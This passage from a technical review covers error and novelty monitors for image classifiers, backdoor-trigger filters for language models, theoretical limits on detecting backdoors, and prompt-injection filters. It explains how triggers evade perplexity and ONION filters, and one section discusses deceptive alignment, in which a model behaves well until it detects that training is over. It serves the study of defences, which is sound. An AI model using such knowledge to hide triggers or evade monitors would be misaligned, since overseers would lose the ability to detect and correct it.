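Flagging an image from a new class is never a false alarm, because the classifier has no label for that class and so always gets it wrong. With brightened images, the detector also rejects every prediction that the classifier still gets right. Milder brightening makes the detector worse on both counts, even though it recognises the brightened images perfectly in every row.

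Error recall also depends on how common foreign images are. They make up half the images in the table, but they may be rare in use. If 1% of 10,000 images come from new classes, the detector catches the 100 errors they cause. But the classifier also makes about 624 errors on the other 9,900 images, and the detector misses nearly all of them, so error recall falls from 94% to 14%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, four that used the logits and two that used the features. One of the feature monitors, Outside-the-Box, is a bounding box in feature space. It clearly had the highest error recall, but it did not stand out in the same way at recognising foreign images. Someone who chose a monitor by how well it recognises foreign images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

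A little information about errors also helped. One classifier misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to be outliers in feature space that enlarged the boxes. Excluding misclassified training images when fitting Outside-the-Box raised its average error recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision, the share of alarms that were real errors, stayed at about 0.68.

Guérin and colleagues doubt that "out-of-distribution" has a clear meaning for single images. For example, there is no natural level of brightness at which a photograph becomes out-of-distribution. They cite earlier work which found that even ordinary test images almost never lie inside the region that the training images enclose, because images have so many dimensions. They recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, because a wrong prediction is much easier to define.

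### Class probabilities against distances

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared the main types of monitor on six image collections, including microscope images of lymph-node tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras. They tested the monitors on ordinary images, images with noise or other damage, images of new varieties of a known class, and images of new classes.

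They scored each monitor by the error rate among the predictions it accepted, averaged over all possible thresholds. Suppose a monitor ranks four predictions from most to least reliable, and they turn out to be right, right, wrong and right. Accepting the top one, two, three or four gives error rates of 0%, 0%, 33% and 25%, which average 15%. If the wrong prediction had been last, the average would have been 6%. The score also improves if training the monitor makes the classifier more accurate, an effect AUROC doesn't measure.

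The table shows some results for a vision transformer (a type of neural network) pretrained on a large general collection of photographs. Lower figures are better.

| Test images | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, ordinary test images | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Tissue from a hospital not in the training data | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Wildlife from new camera locations | 7.1% | 17.0% |
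| CIFAR-100 with damaged images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 with new varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Wildlife, species not in the training data | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, pictures from TinyImageNet | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| House-number classifier, pictures from CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 4.9% |

No method that Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature beat the softmax probability across the whole range. Detectors designed for foreign images had their clearest advantage when the images had nothing to do with the classifier's task, such as animals shown to a classifier of house numbers. (In the last three rows, every foreign image counts as an error, and the researchers left out the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images.)

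This agrees with the chemical benchmark by Klingspohn and colleagues, in which confidence estimates also beat novelty measures. The softmax probability was the better of the two monitors, but it still missed errors. When the tissue came from a new hospital, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from nearly zero to 6.3%.

A rounding problem may have made the softmax probability look worse in earlier studies. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32-bit precision, which rounds 0.99999999 to exactly 1. Many confident predictions then get the same score, so the monitor can't rank them. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the softmax probability had an AUROC for detecting errors of 0.86 at 32 bits and 0.95 at 64 bits.

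### When features omit the difference

The detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated can recognise any foreign image, but real detectors often can't. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the three familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

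The network had learned which traits distinguish a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and dogs share many of them, so its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Li and colleagues were testing how well the detector recognised foreign images, but every dog it accepts is also a classification error, because none of the network's labels is correct for a dog.

To find out whether a better distance formula would help, the researchers gave a detector information it would never have in practice. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and foreign images, using networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. Even this "oracle" could not clearly separate the more difficult foreign images from ordinary ones. With features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its error still exceeded 5%.

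Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method could avoid it. This claim is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, and a more flexible one might find differences it misses. But a detector that has never seen foreign images faces a harder problem than the oracle did.

They also found that real detectors did much worse than the oracle, partly because the detectors give weight to irrelevant features. Using only the most informative directions in feature space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions for one kind of foreign image made the detector worse at recognising other kinds, and selecting them requires examples of the images the detector will encounter.

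The softmax probability has a different weakness in that it can be low for ordinary images. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects, each with its own class, so the network is rightly unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used the softmax probability to separate these photographs from foreign images, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Conversely, a network can be very confident about a foreign image. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, and monitors based on logits also accepted more than 60% of the foreign ones on average.

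This is consistent with the results of Jaeger and colleagues. Flagging a photograph because it contains several objects is a false alarm when the aim is to detect foreign images, but sensible when the aim is to avoid errors. The softmax probability can therefore be poor at recognising foreign images and still be the best available way to identify wrong predictions.

### Red ink and black ink

Dermatologists sometimes mark the skin with ink before they photograph it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the colour of the ink strongly affects whether a detector flags it. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. Some of the test photographs contained ink or charts, and the researchers sorted these by colour.

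The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though black ink looks less like the reddish-brown lesions in the training data and so should be easier to detect. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. On the photographs with real ink and colour charts, the AUROC of feature-based methods was on average 7.1 percentage points lower for colours unlike the lesions' than for similar colours. The average drop was 1.5 points for methods that use the network's output or its last layer of features. Artificially recolouring the charts produced the same pattern, so other differences in the photographs with red and black charts can't fully explain it.

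In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added small squares to the test images. A heart appears bright in an X-ray, and the detector was better at detecting bright squares than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the detector became better at detecting dark squares.

They suggest that colour changes mostly move an image along directions in which the training features vary widely. The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to such directions, as in the earlier example where a shift of 2 counted as half a unit. Removing five of the most colour-sensitive directions reduced the gap. But this may not explain the whole effect, because some detectors that don't use the classifier showed similar drops.

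The missed ink still reduced the classifier's diagnostic accuracy, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black, compared with ordinary photographs. Across colours, the loss of accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.39) with how easily the Mahalanobis distance detected the ink, so a weak novelty signal did not mean the ink was harmless.

### Training a monitor on failures

A monitor meant to catch errors can be trained on examples of them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) for YOLOv8, which finds objects in photographs and draws boxes around them. They considered only its detection of people, and labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it.

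Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general image model trained on unlabeled photographs. It converts both into lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. The researchers trained the monitor on tens of thousands of photographs marked safe or unsafe, so that the angle would be small for safe photographs and large for unsafe ones. For comparison, they fitted three novelty detectors to YOLOv8's features using only the safe photographs.

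| | Trained monitor | Best of the three novelty detectors | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for unsafe photographs, ordinary test set | 0.929 | 0.543 | – |
| People found in accepted photographs, ordinary test set | 84.5% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| AUROC for unsafe photographs, unfamiliar styles | 0.803 | 0.689 | – |
| People found in accepted photographs, unfamiliar styles | 34.2% | 32.8% | 29.1% |

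For the percentages of people found, the researchers set the threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on ordinary photographs. Rejecting photographs at random at that rate would leave the percentage for YOLOv8 at about 64.3%. The novelty detectors did barely better than this on the ordinary test set, which means that the photographs with missed people mostly had familiar features.

Novelty detectors were more useful for cartoons, sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar images. On sketches, one novelty detector found 34.1% of people, while the trained monitor found 29.5%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for new kinds of image as well, but the average in its results is 34.2%.

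Most of the improvement on ordinary photographs probably comes from training on failures with both sets of features, rather than from the angle. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the angle with an ordinary small network that used the same labels and features, YOLOv8 found 83.7% of the people in accepted photographs. With a network trained on the same labels but only DINO's features, it found 69.1%.

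These percentages exclude people in the rejected photographs. YOLOv8 has many chances to miss someone in a picture of a crowd, so a monitor can raise the percentages by rejecting crowds, but a person or another system must then check those photographs.

### Shortcuts and hidden subgroups

A classifier can also make errors on ordinary images because it has learned a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass around them.

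In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that an irrelevant detail, where a chest X-ray was taken, can predict a diagnosis of pneumonia. About 34% of the X-rays they used from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the US National Institutes of Health. A network could identify the source of almost every image, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to indicate left and right. Ranking the combined X-rays by source alone gave an AUROC of about 0.86 for pneumonia.

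A classifier that relied heavily on the marker would diagnose pneumonia in too many healthy patients at Mount Sinai and miss patients with pneumonia at the other institution. A novelty detector fitted to X-rays from both institutions would be unlikely to flag either group, because both markers and both kinds of patient are common in the training data.

A treatment device can have the same effect. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube called a chest drain to remove the air around the lung. In a 2020 paper on what they called hidden stratification, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a classifier trained to find pneumothorax in a large public collection of chest X-rays. They recorded which of the positive test images showed a chest drain.

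| Patients with pneumothorax | Classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The classifier wrongly ranks a random patient with a pneumothorax and a drain below a random patient without a pneumothorax 6% of the time. For pneumothorax patients without a drain, this rises to 23%. Diagnosis matters most for these patients, because those with a drain are already being treated. The overall AUC of 0.87 does not show the difference between the two groups, and the original labels did not record who had a drain.

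A novelty detector is unlikely to help with this subgroup, because most chest X-rays show no drain and the collection contains other untreated patients with pneumothorax. The classifier's confidence may not help either. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work, which found that predictions for images with an unfamiliar object can be as confident as those for ordinary images. They note that this is a particular problem if the object is associated with one of the classes.

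A subgroup missing from the training data is easier to notice, but a distance measure won't necessarily detect it. Jaeger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the broader groups into which CIFAR-100 sorts its classes, after removing one class from each group. With the softmax probability as the monitor, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 1.4% on ordinary images and 7.0% on the missing classes. With the Mahalanobis distance, the rates were 2.1% and 15.8%.

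A detector has a chance of noticing a changed shortcut if the change puts something new in the image, such as a new hospital's marker that is absent from the training data. Removing a shortcut from the training data can also make it detectable later. Anthony and colleagues trained their heart classifier only on X-rays without pacemakers or other support devices, so a pacemaker would be new to that network. But the ink experiments showed that even an object that never appeared in training can be hard to detect if it has certain colours.

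A new combination of familiar details is harder to detect. Suppose every training patient with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) had a drain, and the classifier now receives an X-ray of a collapsed lung without one. A detector can find this new combination only if its features represent both the drain and the collapse. If the classifier could get the right answer from the drain alone during training, it may not have learned features that represent the collapse.

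Sometimes no single image is unusual, but a feature appears more or less often than it did in training. If 10% of the training X-rays show a drain but only 2% of a new clinic's do, a batch of 1,000 from the clinic will contain about 20 drains instead of 100. That difference is far too large to be chance, so a monitor that counts drains would detect it. But the monitor would also raise an alarm if the classifier ignored drains.

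If drains stay just as common but doctors start using them for a different condition, the count doesn't change either. The X-rays do change, because drains now appear next to different signs of disease, but a detector can detect this only if it can recognise those signs.

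## Can an input filter catch a backdoor trigger?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know from the start what triggers it, what the model then does, and which inputs contain the trigger. In cases like the chest drain or the misjudged molecule, they usually discover the hidden mechanism after the model has failed. In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made 100 clean prompts by deleting the trigger from 100 prompts that contained it. The two sets otherwise have the same topics and phrasing, so a filter that tells them apart must be reacting to the trigger.

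In these experiments, recognising triggered prompts is nearly the same as catching harmful outputs, because each of the 40 models gave the attacker's chosen output on at least 87% of triggered prompts. Most triggered prompts that a filter accepts will therefore produce harmful outputs.

### Inspecting the model or judging the input

A defender can search the model for a backdoor before anyone uses it, or judge each input as it arrives. Searching the model can be infeasible. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues planted undetectable backdoors using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. An attacker with the key can slightly alter any input so that the model changes its answer. A defender who can only query the model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. For one training method, even a defender who reads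 all the model's parameters cannot feasibly tell the backdoored model from an ordinary one.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains that judging a single input is a different problem. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that works on single inputs by averaging the model's answers over randomly altered copies of the input. It can neutralise their backdoor if the model satisfies a smoothness assumption, but it has to query the model, whereas an input filter examines only the input.

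### Rare words and pasted patches

The usual filter for text measures perplexity, which is a density score for sentences. A language model, often the small and freely available GPT-2, gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product of the probabilities is 1/256, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4.

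Suppose an attacker adds a trigger word that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other words' probabilities stay the same. The perplexity of the four-word prompt jumps from 4 to 19. In a 50-word prompt that also starts at 4, it rises only to 4.7, which is easy to miss among ordinary differences between prompts.

A filter called ONION is meant to avoid this dilution. It deletes each word in turn, measures how far the text's perplexity falls, and removes the words whose deletion lowers it by more than a threshold.

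Wang, Lin and colleagues tested both filters on language models that start with a blank answer and fill in many words at once. In eight of the 40 models, the trigger was the word "sudo" at the start of the prompt. In the other 32, it was usually a rare word, such as "kerfuffle" or "gallivanted", at a random position. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each method flagged at a 5% false alarm rate. UNMASK, the researchers' own method, also queries the model.

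| Trigger and type of attack | Perplexity | ONION | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sudo", inserting malicious code | 11% | 29% | 100% |
| "sudo", bypassing safety training | 28% | 51% | 100% |
| "sudo", changing an attribute of the answer | 14% | 19% | 99–100% |
| "sudo", inserting other content | 10% | 12% | 95–100% |
| Mostly rare words | about 35% | 56–59% | 99–100% |

The first four rows use the same trigger word in the same place, yet ONION's detection rate ranges from 12% to 51%. The prompt sets differ, and how odd a word looks depends on the words around it.

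In the code prompts, ONION ranked the trigger "sudo" as the most suspicious word 84% of the time but flagged only 29% of the prompts. This is probably because clean prompts also contain odd words, so a threshold that lets most clean prompts through also lets most triggers through.

The image equivalent of a rare word is a pasted patch, such as a sticky note that causes a traffic-sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A patch can be obvious to a person and still barely change an image's distance from the training data in pixel space. Suppose a small photograph is 10 units from its nearest training image, and a patch changes 27 of its 3,072 colour values by 0.5 each. The patch moves the photograph by √(27 × 0.5²) ≈ 2.6 units. If this change is unrelated to the existing differences, the new distance is √(10² + 2.6²) ≈ 10.3. A detector could pick up this 3% increase only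 if the set of photographs were unusually uniform.

### Subtle changes and writing styles

A detector can easily find some changes that people overlook. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) reports tests of a detector on several image triggers, including an invisible pattern, a slight warping of the whole picture and a photographic filter. The detector learned from ten clean images per class and, for most triggers, caught over 96% of the triggered images while accepting 95% of the clean ones. Competing detectors did badly on the subtler triggers.

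This is the strongest result in favour of novelty detection here, but it may not apply to raw pixels, since at least some of the competing methods used features of the images. The test also compared triggered images only with clean ones, so it doesn't show whether the detector would flag a harmless photograph with a similar filter applied.

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested subtle text triggers. They gave Llama, Meta's language model, backdoors that responded to rare strings, a particular sentence structure, or a biblical, Shakespearean or poetic style. A program rewrote the prompts for the sentence-structure trigger. The table shows results for general chat prompts. The researchers counted a detection by ONION only if the model's answer changed from malicious to benign after ONION removed words, so ONION's figures measure harm prevented.

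| Trigger | Perplexity, triggered prompts | Perplexity, clean prompts | ONION, triggered prompts | ONION, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings such as "cf" | 52% | 35% | 54% | 0% |
| Sentence structure | 63% | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| Biblical style | 43% | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| Shakespearean style | 58% | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Poetic style | 56% | 5% | 20% | 7% |

The perplexity filter was worst at separating the rare strings from clean prompts, with a gap of 17 percentage points, and best at separating the sentence structure, with a gap of 58. A rewritten sentence can be awkward throughout, which affects the probability of many words, even though a reader would probably notice "cf" in the middle of a sentence sooner than an opening subordinate clause. ONION has the opposite weakness, because it can delete a stray string but can't remove a style with any single deletion.

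Neither filter was reliable across data sets. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the perplexity filter flagged nearly all prompts with rare strings, but also at least 97% of the clean ones. On one of these sets, it flagged 82% of the biblical prompts and 97% of the clean ones, so the biblical prompts looked more ordinary than the clean ones. On the same two sets, ONION prevented the malicious answer for fewer than 4% of the prompts with rare strings.

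Evaluations of backdoor defences often miss such failures. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 defences, warns that narrow tests give "a false sense of security". Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, one of the more demanding image datasets.

### Ordinary words, topics and dates

A trigger can also be a phrase that fits naturally into the input. *TrapVLA* (2026) reports a test of ONION on written instructions for robots, 37 of them clean and 148 containing such a trigger. At the default threshold, ONION removed part of the trigger from only four of the 148 and never removed a whole one. At the most aggressive threshold, it removed part of the trigger from 57% of the 148, but it also altered 95% of the clean instructions.

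The same can happen when the trigger is an emotional tone. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) presents a backdoor of this kind and tests ONION against several attacks on models that sort news stories by topic. After ONION cleaned the text, one attack still succeeded 26–50% of the time, depending on the model, and two others succeeded at least 98% of the time.

If the trigger is a common word or a topic, the filter has nothing unusual to detect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe backdoors that ordinary users set off unknowingly, for example by mentioning a politician the attacker wants to discredit. If prompts that mention him are as fluent as others, a filter flags them no more often. Only someone who already suspected that his name was a trigger would write a rule to flag it.

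A trigger can be even more ordinary, such as a date or a fact about the setting. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) calls such cues in-distribution triggers, meaning conditions that are part of the program's environment but occur there very rarely. Their rarity helps a filter only if they stand out in the measurements the filter uses.

If an assistant's prompts always include the date, a backdoor could be triggered by the first day of any month. About one prompt in 30 would activate it, and a filter would be no more likely to flag those prompts than ones from the 12th. If the trigger is instead a year later than any in the filter's reference data, the filter may well flag it. But it would then flag every prompt written that year, whether or not the model had a backdoor.

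### No filter works against every attacker

Each of these filters depends on a guess about what triggers look like. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that some such guess is unavoidable. In their main result, the defender has to decide whether an attacker has replaced part of a training set. The defender has the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, and lacks only the distribution of backdoored data. They also assume that clean and backdoored data barely overlap, with a total variation distance of at least 0.999.

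That gap alone makes the task infeasible. Suppose all possible clean data points are equally likely, and the attacker draws only from a random thousandth of them. Each backdoored point is also a possible clean point. If the attacker has replaced the whole training set, the only sign of tampering is that identical points appear sooner than they would in clean data. As with shared birthdays, repeats become likely only when the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possible points.

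Pichler and colleagues calculate the minimum number of training examples a defender would need to keep the error rate at or below 10% against every such attacker. For Iris, a table of flower measurements, the minimum is about 10. For a table of heart-disease patients, it is about 100,000. For black-and-white images of handwritten digits, it is 10¹¹⁶, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector does no better than chance against some attack. A corollary extends this limit to detectors that judge a single input.

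These are worst cases over all attackers, including some that nobody would encounter. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in particular situations, and conclude that a defender has to make assumptions about the attack or the data. They also criticise how researchers test defences, because almost all the evaluations they examined used only backdoored models. An operator who checks many models, most of them clean, also needs to know the false alarm rate on clean models.

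### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a defender who also has the model could do better than a filter that sees only the input. It treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that output 0 or 1, and all belong to a given class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

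1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs from D.
4. A coin toss determines what the defender receives. It is either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with the trigger x*. The defender must say which.

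The defender gets a complete description of the function and can collect its answers on further random inputs from D.

The trigger comes from the same distribution as the ordinary input, so the total variation distance between the two is zero, and a filter that ignores the function is exactly at chance. (The defender wins by default if the attacker fails to find a valid f*, so this assumes that one exists.)

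Drawing the trigger at random makes defence possible for a defender who examines the function itself. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that disagree on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell from the functions which one it was.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose each function answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, they could choose the f that answers 1 at x*, and an f* that answers 1 at some other random input. This would remove an oddity at x* instead of adding one, so f* would look just like an honest function. Drawing the trigger after the attacker chooses f and before they choose f* prevents this.

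### What the defender gains from the model

Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with near certainty if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension. This dimension measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of points to which the class can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s.

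Functions that output 1 when a number exceeds some threshold can give a single point either label. With two points, no threshold gives the smaller one a 1 and the larger one a 0, so the VC dimension of these functions is 1. Functions that output 1 only inside some interval can produce all four patterns on two points, but they cannot produce 1, 0, 1 on three points in increasing order, so their VC dimension is 2. For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension at roughly the number of parameters.

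In a very flexible class of functions, a backdoored function can be impossible to tell from an honest one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, the class includes every pattern of yes-or-no answers to them, and the honest function is a random pattern. The attacker flips only the answer at the trigger, which is one of the 1,000 inputs. The result is another random pattern, and the defender has no reason to think it less likely than the original.

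When ε is much smaller, the defender can win by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Suppose ε is one in a million, and the defender trains a new function on the suspect function's answers to 200,000 random inputs. The chance that f and f* disagree on at least one of these inputs is at most 20%, so the new function usually learns only from answers that the honest function would also have given. The defender then uses the new function to predict the answer for the input in question.

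A single prediction could be wrong, so the defender repeats the procedure with many fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input as a trigger. The proof limits the defender's overall error to about 3 × 1,000/200,000, or 1.5%, when the VC dimension is 1,000, but at 100,000 the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

A defender can catch a backdoor trigger even when the trigger is a familiar input, by comparing the function's output on that input with its outputs on other inputs.

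UNMASK, the last column in the first table, makes more practical use of the model. It hides each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. It also estimates how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the hidden word. It multiplies the two to get a suspicion score, so a word must be both influential and out of place to be flagged.

Neither influence nor the out-of-place score was reliable alone. In one setting, influence had an AUROC of 0.503, because answers legitimately depend on many words. In another, the out-of-place score caught only 66% of the triggered prompts, while the product of the two caught 99%. When Wang, Lin and colleagues computed the out-of-place score using probabilities from a clean copy of the model, the detection rate for the mostly rare-word triggers fell from 99% to 46%, so much of the evidence was in how the compromised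 model itself treated the trigger word.

UNMASK also caught every test prompt when the trigger was an ordinary opening word, such as "please". On models without a backdoor, its false alarm rate was 5.2–7.6%. But these results come from one family of models, and a method that works on one family can fail on another. *ConfGuard*, which checks the model's answer for long runs of words generated with extremely high confidence, caught an average of 97–99% of the attacks on Llama. When Wang, Lin and colleagues adapted it to their models, it caught between 0% and about 50%, at a 5% false alarm rate.

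### When the evidence exists but nobody can compute it

The distillation in the proof takes exponential time, so the proof shows that the evidence exists but doesn't give a practical way to use it. A fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples, because the defender can distil with that algorithm.

Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as Christiano and colleagues show for decision trees whose inputs are random strings of bits and whose questions each ask about one bit. The defender counts the questions the tree asks before it answers, and rejects the input if there are too many. Each question halves the share of inputs that continue down a given branch. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the endpoints that take 20 or more questions to reach therefore receive at most 1,000/2²⁰ of the inputs between them, or about 0.1%. A threshold of 20 questions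 would rarely reject an ordinary input.

The same halving exposes the backdoor. If f reaches its answer at the trigger after *j* questions and f* after *k*, the two functions disagree on at least a share 1/2^(*j*+*k*) of all inputs, because every input with the same answers to those questions gets the same two outputs as the trigger. If ε is 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, *j* + *k* must be at least 40. The trigger is random, so f almost certainly needs fewer than 20 questions there, and f* must need more than 20. The defender can therefore run the tree once and count the questions, without training anything. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it uses how the function arrived at its answer.

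For general computer circuits of reasonable size, no fast defence exists if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One is that a program can obfuscate circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two identically behaving circuits an obfuscated version came from. Under both assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer only at the trigger, and no defender with realistic computing power will do noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computing power would still win, because ε is tiny compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension.

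This result is stronger in one respect than that of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose backdoors go undetected by someone who inspects a model without a particular input to judge. Here the defender has the trigger itself and still can't recognise it. But the result concerns an artificial construction, so it doesn't show that every backdoor in a neural network is this well hidden.

### A cue that the model chooses itself

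Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly because they worry that an AI system nobody has tampered with might behave well in training and badly once it detects signs that training is over. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. In the analogy, ordinary training takes the place of the attacker, f is a system that behaves well everywhere, f* is the deceptive system, and x* is an input with a cue that triggers the bad behaviour.

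Part of the analogy is encouraging. If the deceptive system often disagreed with the well-behaved one on training inputs, training would correct it. ARC therefore argues that ε is likely to be small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, assuming that training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Detection should then be statistically possible, by the theorem.

A system that reasons about its situation does not pick its trigger at random. ARC regards this as the main flaw in the analogy between the backdoor game and deceptive alignment, and doubts that distillation would carry over from one to the other. Distillation works in the game because a random trigger is unlikely to affect the samples used to train the new model. In deceptive alignment, training on examples produced the problem, so training a new model may produce it again. Other methods that look for a simpler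 or more typical version of the model have a similar weakness, because deceptive reasoning may be a general strategy that they favour.

The random trigger is also unrealistic in a way that makes input filters less effective. In the game, the trigger is as ordinary as any other input, whereas ARC describes the cues in deceptive alignment as out-of-distribution inputs. The proof that a filter does no better than chance therefore doesn't directly apply to those cues, and a filter might notice, for example, the first prompt that mentions an event from after training.

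Flagging prompts that mention recent events would be of limited use, because once the system is in service, harmless prompts mention them too, and the filter would flag those whether or not the system is deceptive. A capable system could also infer that training is over from a new combination of familiar details. A filter could miss that combination, just as it could miss an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain.

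The obfuscation result applies only loosely to networks produced by ordinary training. ARC thinks such training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Developers can, however, observe the whole training process. A record of it might help them recognise a trigger, much as the attacker's secret key would let a defender easily recognise the trigger in the cryptographic construction.

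Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences like the one for decision trees. If a system must detect that training is over before it misbehaves, the part that detects this should be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. They concede that they have few examples of such defences. They also give a backdoored logical formula in which every step receives inputs that are common for that step, so a defence that checks each step separately for unusual activity would miss the backdoor.

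## What does input novelty reveal about language models and agents?

A novelty detector compares new texts with a set of familiar ones. Most monitors use a reference set of normal requests that is much smaller than the language model's training data, because the training data are vast and developers often don't disclose them. A request unlike those in the reference set can therefore count as novel even if the training data contain millions of texts like it.

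### What makes a text unusual?

One measure of novelty is how improbable the wording is. A perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, is well suited to catching attacks on language models that add a string of gibberish found by an optimisation program. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for long texts that averages the words' log-probabilities within a sliding window, so that a long email doesn't mask a short burst of gibberish. According to the paper, the filter will probably work only against attacks that people can't read as language, and it may raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which are naturally improbable.

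Attackers can evade a perplexity detector by writing fluent prompts. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity detector flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attack prompts at any of five thresholds, including 346 in which the attack succeeded.

A second measure is distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network, the encoder, computes from a text. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so "How do I boil an egg?" is close to "What's the best way to cook eggs?", although the two share few words. The encoder is not part of the monitored model, so a text's embedding stays the same whatever that model does, and the detector still works in input space.

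Both measures and the results of any test depend on the reference set. The prompts labeled benign in JailbreakBench, a collection of test prompts, include a request for an email that asks a user for login credentials. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that a detector separated harmful prompts well from routine requests, but the harmful prompts overlapped substantially with borderline ones like this. That detector works on the model's internals, but an input filter faces the same difficulty.

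### A filter trained only on safe prompts

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue that a filter should learn what safe requests look like instead of listing known dangers. They trained their detector, T3, on about 40,000 prompts, all of them harmless.

T3 uses three encoders. For each, it draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's nearest neighbours, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any ball and how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, and records whether any reference prompts fall inside it and what share of them do. A density model or a one-class classifier, fitted to harmless prompts, turns the resulting twelve numbers into a score. (The size of the ball around the new prompt depends on the other prompts under test, so a prompt's score can change with its batch.)

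The table shows the share of safe prompts that T3's one-class version flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the harmful ones. The last column gives the lowest rate among the specialised safety models and commercial moderation services in the same test.

| Source of harmful texts | T3 | Best safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
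| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 73.8% |

These are good results for a detector trained without any harmful prompts, but they depend heavily on the method. Most of the older novelty detectors that Ganguly and colleagues adapted to embeddings had false alarm rates above 90% on the toxicity collections.

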